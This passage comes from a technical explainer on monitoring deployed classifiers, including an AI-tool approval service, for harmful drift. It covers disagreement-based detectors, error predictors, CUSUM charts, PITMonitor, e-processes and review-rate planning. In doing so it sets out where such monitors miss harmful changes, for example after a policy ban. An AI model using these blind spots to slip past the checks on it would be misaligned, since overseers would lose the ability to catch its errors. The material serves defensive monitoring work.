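Kivimäki and colleagues compared these methods on synthetic data in which the inputs changed but the right answers didn't. Plain average confidence often did best, although the ranking depended heavily on the case. In many cases, every estimate's error grew in line with the calibration error. Two of the four researchers work for NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software.

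Better calibration before deployment helps with ordinary inaccuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrates confidence separately for each class, which improves the accuracy estimate when one class is much rarer than another, as bad requests are here. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) averages calibrated scores separately for each verdict of a safety classifier. The method requires scores calibrated to current traffic, and the paper warns that a calibration fitted to earlier labels may become invalid when traffic shifts. The operator would need new labels to check whether this had happened.

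### Disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. If they give different answers to a new case, the data probably didn't determine how to judge it. A rise in disagreement may therefore mean the model has moved outside the range where it is reliable.

D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, generates the alternative models cheaply. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three stages:

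1. **Train.** The model's last layer learns a distribution of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single output. The average over this distribution gives the model's official verdict, ȳᵢ.
2. **Calibrate.** The operator draws a batch of m held-out cases that resemble the training data, for which D3M needs no labels. It samples K alternative sets of verdicts, ŷᵢₖ, and calculates how often each set differs from the official one: disagreement(k) = (1/m) × the number of cases where ŷᵢₖ ≠ ȳᵢ. It keeps the largest of the K values. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
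3. **Deploy.** D3M does the same calculation on each batch of m new cases. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the normal values.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to have become less accurate. They set α = 0.10, which means that about one ordinary batch in ten sets off an alarm. They compared D3M with several other methods, including Detectron, which trains a new model to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch.

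| Detection rate | Heart disease, new hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Camelyon17 tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, 10 cases | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M, 20 cases | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| D3M, 50 cases | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, 50 cases | 82% | 83% | 96% |

D3M needs neither the original training data nor any retraining after deployment, but it usually had a somewhat lower detection rate than Detectron, and its results were unstable. On the heart-disease data, its detection rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

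The researchers used hospital records to test whether D3M ignores harmless shifts. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days and applied it to later admissions. The model's performance barely changed over time, and D3M raised few alarms, while tests that only measured differences in the data raised many. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with increasing numbers of patients over 85. This model's performance fell, and D3M's detection rate rose with the share of older patients.

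The mathematical link between disagreement and error holds only if the right answer for each case stays the same. Even then, D3M can fail if the alternative models disagree with the official one at least as much on the old data as on the new. Its chance of detecting a harmful shift is then at most on the order of the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues show that a more accurate original model makes this failure less likely.

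In the running example, all the alternative models learned from the same data, in which every use of the tool was harmless. At the standard sampling setting, D3M would reject a request scored 1% about 1% of the time, so the 300 new requests would add about three disagreements a day. For approved requests, the expected number of disagreements per sampled set of verdicts is the sum of their scores, the same figure that average confidence gives. An independently trained model might do better, as the second classifier did on Leong's 22 prompts, but only if it learned something the first model didn't.

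D3M also requires access to the model's last layer. Nguyen and colleagues note on their project page that D3M doesn't yet work for classifiers made by prompting a language model, which excludes systems built like Claude Code's auto mode.

### Predicting the model's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, an error predictor, to predict the size of the original model's error from the features of a case. They train it on labelled cases that the original model didn't learn from. Its predictions can be inaccurate as long as they are usually higher for cases with larger errors.

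The researchers use additional labelled cases to set two thresholds, one that defines a large error and one above which the predictor flags a case. They choose the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After deployment, the method measures the share of cases flagged and corrects it for expected false flags.

Suppose the predictor flags 400 of 10,000 calibration cases, of which 340 have large errors and 60 don't. After deployment, it flags 6% of cases. Subtracting the 0.6% falsely flagged in calibration leaves 5.4%, compared with the 3.4% correctly flagged in calibration. The method raises an alarm if this increase of 2 percentage points exceeds the combined margins for sampling error plus any increase the operator has chosen to tolerate. The margin for the new cases accounts for checking after every case, which limits the probability of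 ever raising a false alarm.

That limit depends on the assumption that the share of cases that are flagged but have small errors does not rise above its calibration level. In the experiments, this held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was usually less than one percentage point, which Amoukou and colleagues consider small. But one percentage point is ten times the approval service's original miss rate, so an excess that hardly matters for a model with frequent errors could easily cause a false alarm here.

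To test the method, the researchers removed many cases of particular kinds from the training data of four datasets, then gradually brought such cases back after deployment. The method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged as harmful using the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the predictor's average output without the two thresholds detected 67% of these shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false.

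The same paper compares the error-predictor method with Detectron on health-survey data. Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 cases that contained no shift. In larger batches with shifts, it detected at least 96% of the harmful ones, but about 60% of its alarms were false. The error-predictor method detected between 40% and 74%, with false alarms at 2% to 4%. Amoukou and colleagues construct an example to show how Detectron's false alarms can arise. The original model judges all the shifted cases correctly, but a second model that performs similarly on the training data disagrees with it on many of the shifted cases.

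An error predictor is most useful for weaknesses that already appear in the labelled data. In one experiment, a classifier of face photographs performed poorly on men with blond hair, and the shift made such photographs more common. The calibration photographs came from the same collection, so the predictor could learn about this group in advance. The approval service has no labelled examples of the new requests. Every labelled use of the tool was harmless and correctly approved, so a predictor trained on those labels would predict that the model is right again.

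### A limit on every method without labels

Suppose the company bans sharing code through public websites, as in the earlier example, but staff keep making the same requests. The model still approves 2,090 requests a day that it should now reject. Daily misses rise from 100 to 2,190, but the requests and scores look the same as before.

No monitor can detect this change without new labels or some other information about the ban. Let T be any statistic that a monitor calculates from current requests, the outputs of models on those requests, old labelled data and random numbers. Compare a world where the ban has come into force with one where it hasn't. The requests have the same distribution P(x) in both worlds. The models apply the same calculations to them, and the old data are the same. Everything that goes into T therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does T:

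P(alarm | standard changed) = P(alarm | standard unchanged)

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate. If it is 5%, the monitor will raise an alarm by chance 5% of the time after the policy change. A more sensitive threshold would increase both probabilities equally.

The argument also applies to the new kind of bad request. Imagine that the 300 new requests were harmless, perhaps because an office had started using the tool for a new purpose, but were otherwise indistinguishable to the monitor from the harmful ones. A test might correctly report that traffic had changed, but it would do so equally often in both cases. The following daily averages leave out random variation:

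| Daily figure | Before | After the new bad requests | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests scored about 1% | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| Largest gap in the KS test | 0 | 0.0029 | 0 |
| Misses estimated from average confidence | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| Disagreements on approvals per sampled set | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| Actual misses | 100 | 400 | 2,190 |

Published guarantees don't contradict this limit. D3M's guarantee of detection assumes that the right answers haven't changed. The theorem by Amoukou and colleagues limits false alarms, so a monitor that raises no alarm after the ban satisfies it. In practice, staff may respond to a ban by making fewer of the banned requests, which a test on inputs could detect. The test would then raise an alarm because staff were obeying the rule, and might not raise one if they ignored it.

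### Adjusting thresholds without fresh labels

An operator may want the system to become more cautious automatically after an alarm. Leong tested one way to do this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible verdicts instead of a single one. The method uses old labelled cases to decide how much probability a verdict needs to stay in the set. If exactly one verdict remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise it abstains, which for an approval service would mean escalating the request.

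Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right verdict. Standard conformal prediction guarantees a chosen level of coverage, such as 90%, if the old and new cases come from the same source. When the inputs have shifted, giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones can restore the guarantee. This works only if the weights are accurate and the right verdict for any given case hasn't changed.

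Leong's version estimates the weights roughly and carries no guarantee. On paraphrased harmful prompts, one classifier's coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. The other three classifiers had coverage of only 19% to 37% after reweighting. The program that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the same minimum weight and the adjustment had almost no effect. Reducing the internal representations to 32 dimensions raised two of these classifiers' coverage on known jailbreaks, from 55.5% to 88.5% and from 69% to 89.5%.

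All the old prompts in this test were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the right verdicts changed along with the inputs. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained. A system can reach 100% coverage by always returning both verdicts, but then every request would go to a person.

Even high coverage would not protect the approval service, because 98.7% of its requests after the drift are good, and a system that approved everything would exceed a 90% coverage target. Reweighting could make the problem worse, because the old requests most similar to the new ones are harmless uses of the same tool, and giving them more weight would make approval seem safer.

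Without fresh labels, an operator can still control how many requests go to human reviewers, because that number depends only on the scores. The operator can also control a test's false-alarm rate while ordinary traffic resembles the traffic used to set the test. But no adjustment based on unlabelled traffic can guarantee the miss rate unless the operator assumes something about how requests relate to the right verdicts.

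### Deciding where to look

These signals are more useful when they direct reviewers to particular requests. In the running example, the number of requests scored about 1% rises by 15%. The rise could be harmless, but checking it takes little time. If reviewers examine 30 randomly chosen requests from that band, they will find about four bad ones on average. If they instead examined 30 chosen from all 100,000 approvals, they would find at least one bad request on about 11% of days. If the operator also notices that the tool has become more common, reviewers can sample its uses and find the problem even faster. MLDemon, a monitoring system, also uses unlabelled data to help determine when to request labels from experts.

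The operator should do the extra checks in addition to the random ones, and record each request's chance of review so that the extra checks don't distort the estimated miss rate. If the operator had stopped checking approvals at random because all the signals were normal, nobody would have seen the 2,190 daily misses after the ban. With a random check of 1% of approvals, careful reviewers who knew about the new rule would have found about 22 of them on the first day.

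## Alarms that stay valid under continuous checking

Suppose an operator tests the model's error rate every day and raises an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. Even if nothing has gone wrong, each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If the days are independent, the first false alarm comes after 20 days on average, and the chance of a year without one is 0.95^365, or about 1 in 135 million.

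The approval service would do slightly better because misses come in whole numbers. When people check 1,000 approvals a day and the true miss rate is 0.1%, they find at least three misses on 8% of days and at least four on 1.9%. A daily test at the 5% level therefore needs a threshold of four misses. It would still raise a false alarm about once every 53 days, and at least one in 99.9% of years.

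Testing all the labels collected so far, instead of each day's labels separately, slows the false alarms but doesn't stop them. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated streams of yes/no outcomes with a constant rate of 60%. They calculated a textbook lower confidence bound that should exceed the true rate only 10% of the time. The bound met that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recalculated it after every outcome, the share of streams in which it had exceeded the true rate at least once soon passed 10%.

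The operator could instead divide the 5% among all future tests, for example by giving the test on day i a share proportional to 1/i². The shares never total more than 5%, however long the monitoring lasts, but they shrink quickly. By day 100 the daily test may raise a false alarm only 0.0003% of the time, so an alarm requires at least nine misses among the day's 1,000 checks. After the drift in the running example, when the miss rate is 0.4%, a test with that threshold raises an alarm on only 2% of days.

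Popular drift detectors have the same problem. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that ADWIN limits false alarms within a single window of data, but the number of windows keeps growing.

### Two kinds of guarantee

An alarm can be checked continuously and still have a limited chance of ever going off falsely. With a limit of 5%, at least 95% of operators whose models stay sound would never see a false alarm, even if they watched forever.

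The alternative is to accept that false alarms will happen and control how often they do. The usual measure is the average run length, the average time to a false alarm when nothing has gone wrong. An operator might require this average to be at least 1,000 days.

An alarm rule can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, a rule could flip a coin on the first day, raise an alarm on heads and otherwise wait until day 1,999. Its average run length is 1,000 days, yet half of its users get a false alarm on the first day. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that this can't happen with a class of alarms called e-detectors. If an e-detector guarantees an average run length of b, the chance of a false alarm by time t is at most t/b. For b = 1,000 days, the chance is at most 0.1% on the first day and 5% in the first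 50 days.

Time here can be counted in labels instead of days, so that days without reviews don't use up any of the permitted false alarms.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

Franck and colleagues designed a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for calibration. It compares two explanations of each verdict: that the model's score s is right, and that the true probability is some other value g. The operator chooses in advance how g differs from s:

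odds of g = δ × (odds of s)^γ

With δ = 2 and γ = 1, for example, the chart looks for scores that understate the odds of rejection by half. The evidence from each verdict is the logarithm of how much better g explains it:

- W = log(g / s) if the reviewer rejects the request
- W = log((1 − g) / (1 − s)) if the reviewer approves it

For a request scored 1%, g is 1.98%. A rejection adds 0.68 and an approval subtracts 0.01, so it takes nearly 70 approvals to cancel one rejection. The chart keeps a running total, C, which can't go below zero:

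Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

The reset at zero stops a long good period from hiding a later problem. With the four score bands used earlier and 1,000 randomly chosen approvals a day, the evidence total falls by about 0.3 a day before the drift and rises by about 1.75 a day after it. Without the reset, 100 good days would leave the total at −30, and it would take about 17 days of drift to get back to zero.

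The operator should leave the escalated cases out of this chart. Their scores are still right, so the 3,000 verdicts on them each day would subtract about 163 from the total. That would keep the total close to zero even while the model approved 400 bad requests a day.

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a control limit. Franck and colleagues recalculate the limit at every step, because the scores keep changing. They simulate thousands of sets of verdicts in which the model's scores are exactly right, and calculate the running total for each. They set the limit so that a share α of the simulated totals exceed it, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step. The simulation then continues from the totals that stayed below the limit.

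With α = 0.5%, a false alarm should take 200 steps on average, with about half coming within the first 138. In simulations with calibrated scores, the average was between 205 and 234 steps. When the scores were wrong, the alarm came after an average of 14 to 43 steps, depending on the error and the number of cases per step. These simulations used scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about half of the outcomes were positive. An approval service with one miss in 1,000 approvals gets much less information from each label.

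Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on the image classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals. They trained and recalibrated it without pictures of aeroplanes or birds, then showed it 8,000 pictures of other things followed by 2,000 of aeroplanes and birds. The chart raised no alarm during the first 8,000 and raised one after 47 pictures of aeroplanes and birds. They had set α to 0.001% per picture, so the chance of a false alarm in the first 8,000 was only about 8% in any case.

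The test was easy in two ways. The researchers recalibrated the classifier on the same pictures they later used for monitoring, which ensured the chart started from good calibration. The new kinds of picture also arrived all at once, whereas an approval service would receive new bad requests mixed with ordinary ones.

The choice of g strongly affects which calibration errors a chart detects. In the same case study, a chart for underestimated probabilities and another for overly extreme scores both raised alarms, but charts for the opposite errors did not. An operator who doesn't know which way calibration will fail can run several charts, but each one adds false alarms.

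### PITMonitor

The CUSUM chart assumes the scores are right to begin with. Farran's PITMonitor tests for a change in calibration, whether or not calibration was good at the start. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model assigned to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If a model gives a 70% chance that a delivery will take 30 minutes or less, and it takes exactly 30 minutes, the PIT is 0.7. PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the model is calibrated. When it is miscalibrated they are uneven, but their distribution stays the same as long as nothing changes.

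PITMonitor works in four steps:

1. **Rank.** It ranks each new PIT value among all the values so far and turns the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, with a little random noise to smooth out the gaps. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. **Bet.** It divides the range from 0 to 1 into B bins and keeps a histogram of past values of p. The payoff for a new p is B times the share of past values in its bin. With ten bins, a bin with 20% of past values pays 2 and a bin with 5% pays 0.5. Before any data arrive, every bin has a count of one.
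3. **Combine.** It multiplies the payoffs together. Because it doesn't know when a change might happen, it starts a new product at every case. The product that starts at case k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), and these weights add up to 1.
4. **Compare.** It raises an alarm when the weighted sum reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm.

If nothing has changed, each payoff averages 1, so the bets can't make money on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, stopping at $20 would yield an average profit. This result is Ville's inequality, and a running measure of evidence that obeys it is called an e-process. The operator can check an e-process as often as they like without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

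The weighted sum needs little computing power. If wₜ is the weight for a product that starts at case t, and eₜ is the payoff, then:

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Farran tested PITMonitor with α set to 5% on a model that predicted a number. The test used 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%.

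| Type of change | PITMonitor: mean delay | ADWIN: mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all features | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Gradual, affecting all features | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Local, expanding in three stages | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

ADWIN was also more reliable here, with 99.1% detection and 0.9% false alarms, but its false alarms are not guaranteed to stay rare in a longer stream. Four of the seven other detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in around 90% of streams or more. The delay of 1,919 cases under local drift is more than three-quarters of the time available after the change. Evidence built up slowly while the change affected only a small region, and most of it came from the later, larger stages.

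PITMonitor's signal also fades, because it ranks new values against all earlier ones, including those that arrived after the change. Once there are 2,500 cases on each side of a change, half of the comparison values belong to the new pattern, and the ranks are becoming evenly spread again. If the evidence hasn't reached the threshold by then, it may never do so. A long stable period before the change makes this worse, because the new data must outweigh more old data in the histogram. Farran suggests using fewer bins or occasionally resetting the histogram.

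For yes/no outcomes, PIT values need adjusting because many would tie. Farran mentions random tie-breaking in a footnote but doesn't test it. The standard method gives an approved request with score s a random number between 0 and 1 − s, and a rejected one a random number between 1 − s and 1.

This works poorly for the new requests in the running example. They make up 0.3% of the approvals. Each has a score of 1% and deserves rejection, so its number falls between 0.99 and 1. About 1.3% of all numbers therefore fall in that range instead of 1%. Even a perfect histogram would gain only about 0.0004 per label on the log scale. If the drift began after 10,000 labels, PITMonitor would need more than 50,000 more labels to reach its threshold. By then, more than four-fifths of its comparison values would come from after the drift, so it would probably never raise an alarm.

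### Betting on the error rate

If the operator only wants to know whether the model makes too many mistakes, they can bet on the mistakes directly. Let L be 1 if a reviewer finds that a sampled approval was a miss, and 0 if the approval was correct. The evidence M starts at 1, and each label multiplies it:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(Lₜ − τ))

Here τ is the tolerated error rate and λ is the size of the bet, which the operator must choose before seeing the label. λ must be at least 0 and less than 1/τ, so that the evidence always stays positive. If the true error rate is q, each factor averages 1 + λ(q − τ). This average is at most 1 when q is at most τ, so the gambling argument applies again. If the alarm is raised when the evidence reaches 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

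This method doesn't use scores at all, so it also works for systems that don't produce them, like Claude Code's auto mode.

Suppose τ is 0.1% and the true rate has risen to 0.4%. A larger bet gains more from each miss but loses more on each correct approval. Since the evidence is a product, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors:

G(λ) = q log(1 + λ(1 − τ)) + (1 − q) log(1 − λτ)

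Setting the derivative to zero gives the best bet:

λ = (q − τ) / (τ(1 − τ)) = 0.003 / 0.000999 ≈ 3.003

With this bet, a miss multiplies the evidence by q/τ, which is 4. A correct approval multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − τ), or about 0.997. Putting these factors back into the formula gives:

G = q log(q/τ) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − τ))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true error rate and the tolerated one. It measures how quickly data from a model with error rate q count against the claim that the rate is τ. In the example:

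G = 0.004 × 1.386 − 0.996 × 0.00301 ≈ 0.00255 per label

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so the evidence takes about 3.00/0.00255, or 1,175 labels, to reach 20. A sample of that size contains about five misses. If three misses occur within the first 380 labels, the alarm goes off at the third. The actual average is about 200 labels longer than this estimate, because the evidence quadruples with each miss and usually jumps past 20. The number of days this takes depends on the review rate.

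The size of the change matters even more. The best bet needs about 7,700 labels if the error rate rises only to 0.2%, but about 210 if it rises to 1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay shrinks as the gap between the old and new error rates grows.

### Choosing the bet

The best bet depends on the new error rate, which the operator doesn't know. The following table shows what happens when the true rate is 0.4% but the operator chooses the bet that would be best for some other rate:

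| Rate the bet is designed for | Factor for a miss | Factor for a correct approval | Growth per label | Labels to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.999 | 0.00178 | 1,690 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 0.997 | 0.00255 | 1,175 |
| 0.8% | 8 | 0.993 | 0.00131 | 2,280 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.991 | 0.00020 | 15,200 |

Betting too little requires a few hundred extra labels, while betting too much can nearly stop the evidence from growing. The operator can avoid choosing by running all four bets and averaging their evidence. The average is always at least a quarter of the best bet's evidence, so it needs at most about 540 more labels than that bet to reach the threshold.

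Another option is to adjust the bet as labels arrive. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, estimate the mean m and variance v of past errors and use:

λ = (m − τ) / (v + (m − τ)²)

Timans and colleagues set λ to zero if the formula gives a negative result and cap it at 1/(2τ). The formula approximates the best bet, but poorly when errors are rare. With the exact values for a 0.4% error rate, it gives a bet of 0.75 instead of 3, and the evidence takes about 2,000 labels to reach 20. They tested it with a tolerated error rate of 10%, where the poor approximation matters less.

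None of these bets protects the operator from bad labels. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of good requests, the evidence would pass 20 after about 270 labels, even if the model's miss rate were still 0.1%. The second check on rejections described earlier is therefore essential when τ is this low.

### Tests of risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor to ignore shifts that do no harm. It raises an alarm only if the model's error rate, or another measure of loss, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They compare two confidence bounds:

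- an upper bound on the original error rate, from a fixed set of labelled cases
- a lower bound on the error rate since deployment, which they update as labels arrive

The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. Allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. The lower bound must remain valid however often people check it. One way to build such a bound is to bet against every possible error rate at once and take the lowest rate that the evidence hasn't yet ruled out.

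In one experiment, a classifier trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digits within the image consistently raised an alarm, while blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them did not, although people would probably find the moved digits the easiest to read. In another experiment, which used photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm.

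The upper bound on the original error rate could be too loose for an approval service. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 labelled cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, which is 25 times the service's original miss rate. The margin shrinks when errors are rare, but even the earlier handover test, with no misses in 3,000 approvals, leaves an upper bound of about 0.1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow an operator who already knows the tolerable error rate to skip the upper bound and compare the lower bound with τ.

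Timans and colleagues tested betting on three kinds of data: photographs gradually mixed with images of house numbers, satellite images from later years than the training data, and readings from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. Comparing the average error with the tolerated rate gave quick alarms but too many false ones. Of the methods with a guarantee against false alarms, betting had the shortest delays. The guarantee covers each monitor separately, so an operator who runs one for each of 100 tools should expect more false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20 to 2,000 would restore the 5% limit across all 100, but each monitor would then need about 3,000 labels to detect a rise to 0.4%.

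### Drift after a long good period

The two approaches define a harmful change differently. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the average error rate since deployment, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). Timans and colleagues monitor the current rate. The average can respond slowly when the current rate changes. Suppose the tolerated rate is 0.2% and the model averages a 0.1% miss rate over its first 100,000 labels. If the rate then rises to 0.4%, the average won't pass 0.2% for another 50,000 labels.

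Betting on the current rate can also become slow to detect drift. While the miss rate is 0.1%, the bet of 3.003 loses about 0.0016 per label on the log scale. After 10,000 labels, the evidence has typically fallen to around one ten-millionth, and it needs about 6,300 labels of drifted data just to return to 1. This is why the worst-case delay that Timans and colleagues derive grows with the time before the change. Their adjustable bet loses less because it falls to zero when past errors are within the tolerated rate. But the average of past errors then has to rise above that rate before betting resumes, so they often calculate the average from recent labels only.

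Restarting the evidence solves the problem. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo describe two ways to do this, where eₜ is the factor for the latest label:

- CUSUM: Mₜ = eₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)
- Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

The CUSUM version resets to 1 whenever the evidence falls below 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts version starts a new bet with every label and adds up the results. Both are e-detectors, and an alarm at threshold b has an average run length of at least b labels. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the classic charts of the same names are also e-detectors.

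Restarting replaces a limit on ever raising a false alarm with a limit on how often false alarms happen. A threshold of 20 now guarantees an average run length of only 20 labels. At 1,000 labels a day, a guarantee of one year requires a threshold of 365,000. An operator who wants to keep the stricter guarantee can use weighted start times, as PITMonitor does. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed after the miss rate rises to 0.4%:

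| Method | Drift after 10,000 labels | Drift after 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One bet, never restarted, threshold 20 | 7,500 | 64,600 |
| Weighted start times, threshold 20 | 8,400 | 10,200 |
| CUSUM restarts, threshold 365,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The guarantee for CUSUM restarts is also very conservative when errors are rare. Evidence can rise above 1 only when reviewers find a miss, which happens about once per 1,000 labels before the drift. By a rough calculation, the true average run length in this example is close to 1,000 times the threshold. A threshold of about 370 would then limit false alarms to about one a year, and the alarm would detect the drift after about 2,300 labels. The operator should check this threshold by simulation. These estimates hold only if the labels are independent and the miss rate before the drift is no higher than assumed.

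### What each alarm responds to

The three alarms measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong:

| | Calibration CUSUM | PITMonitor | Betting on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an alarm when | Scores are wrong in the chosen direction | Calibration changes in any way | Errors exceed τ |
| Scores were always wrong but haven't changed | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm only if errors exceed τ |
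| Calibration improves | No alarm if the scores become right | May raise an alarm | No alarm |
| Limit on false alarms | Chance at each step | Chance of ever having one | Either chance of ever having one or average run length |

An alarm after an improvement can be useful, since it may reveal that somebody changed the model or the rules. Farran suggests looking at the histogram afterwards to see which way calibration moved. But an operator who has to stop the service at every alarm would want one that responds only to harm.

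In the earlier example of a relaxed rule, where reviewers reject only 600 escalated requests a day, the model escalates too much but approves no more bad requests than before. Verdicts from the queue would set off PITMonitor or a CUSUM chart that looks for overestimated risk, but a bet on the miss rate would correctly show no increase. For the new bad requests in the running example, however, the bet on misses gains about six times as much evidence per label as PITMonitor could.

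Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar difference when they tested an older method that, like PITMonitor, ranks new cases against earlier ones. The evidence looked much the same whether slow drift was harmful or harmless. If the data were bad from the first case, the method detected nothing, because there was no earlier period to compare with.

### Late labels

These delays are all measured in labels, but the operator also has to wait for each label to arrive. If verdicts take two weeks, the alarm comes two weeks later, and the drifted model approves another 5,600 bad requests in that time. Adding reviewers can shorten the time needed to collect 1,175 labels, but it can shorten the two-week wait only if a shortage of reviewers caused it.

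Processing labels in batches adds a smaller delay. With weekly batches, the evidence may reach the threshold just after one batch and go unnoticed until the next. The extra wait is at most a week and doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for both batches and late labels.

The problem is more serious when the wait depends on the verdict. Reviewers may approve an obviously harmless request in seconds but spend a week discussing a doubtful one. The first labels to arrive then contain too few misses, and the evidence of drift falls while the model gets worse. If customers report harmful approvals before routine checks finish, the early labels contain too many misses and may cause a false alarm. The operator can avoid both errors by using a day's verdicts only after every sampled request from that day has one, but this delays the day's evidence until the slowest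 review is finished.

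## Setting a fixed review rate

Alarm delays are easiest to calculate in labels, but the operator needs to know them in days. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that a delay of 60 samples is two months for someone who takes one sample a day and one second for someone who takes 60 a second. The conversion is a simple division:

days to detection ≈ labels needed ÷ labels per day

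At a review rate of b, people produce 100,000 × b labels a day from the automatic approvals. The number of labels needed depends on how much evidence the alarm requires and how much each label adds:

labels needed ≈ log A ÷ G

Here A is the average run length in labels, log is the natural logarithm and G is the evidence per label. The previous section derived G = 0.00255 for a rise in the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) sets the limit of a CUSUM chart at log A, which keeps the average run length at A or more. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives the same ratio, (log A)/G, for the shortest achievable worst-case delay when A is very large.

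Suppose the operator accepts at most one false alarm per 100 days on average. At b = 1%, people check 1,000 approvals a day, so A is 100,000 labels. The natural logarithm of A is 11.5, and dividing that by 0.00255 gives about 4,500 labels, or 4.5 days.

| Review rate | Labels a day | A, in labels | Labels needed | Days to detection | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 100 | 1,800 | 1,800 (about five years) | 542,000 |
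| 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 3,600 | 36 | 10,800 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 | 1,350 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 500,000 | 5,100 | 1.0 | 310 |

The last column counts the 300 daily misses that the drift adds to the service's existing 100. The first row is Christiano's coin, which he proposed for a different purpose.

Increasing reviews from 100 to 1,000 a day makes detection eight times faster, not ten. Each 100-day period now includes ten times as many labels, so keeping false alarms to one per 100 days requires more evidence before the alarm goes off.

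These figures are first-order approximations, which keep only the largest term in the delay. They also assume that reviewers are careful, that verdicts arrive immediately, and that the operator designed the chart for the right new error rate.

### How rough the approximation is

Real detectors can be much slower than the formula suggests. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the formula to programs that watch a language model's output for the point where it starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the formula gave a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases and took 11 to 13 tokens on those. According to Itkin, the largest cause of the extra delay was that the detector's learned score carried only about 22% of the evidence in the data. An operator who bets on the wrong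 error rate wastes evidence in a similar way.

At the approval service, the formula instead overestimates the delay. Misses are so rare before the drift that this limit is stricter than necessary (see the previous section).

If the operator instead sets the limit so that false alarms actually average one per 100 days, detection takes about 8 days at a review rate of 0.1%, 1.6 days at 1% and half a day at 5%. With one label a day, the operator could raise an alarm at the first miss. This rule would cause a false alarm about once every 1,000 days and detect the drift after 250 days on average, by which time the model would have made 75,000 extra misses.

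*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) sets the limit for yes/no labels by approximation or simulation, and notes that the limit usually can't match the target average run length exactly. For example, a chart that signals at the first miss has an average run length of 1,000 labels. The next strictest setting requires two misses within about 460 labels, which raises the average to 3,700, and no setting gives an average in between.

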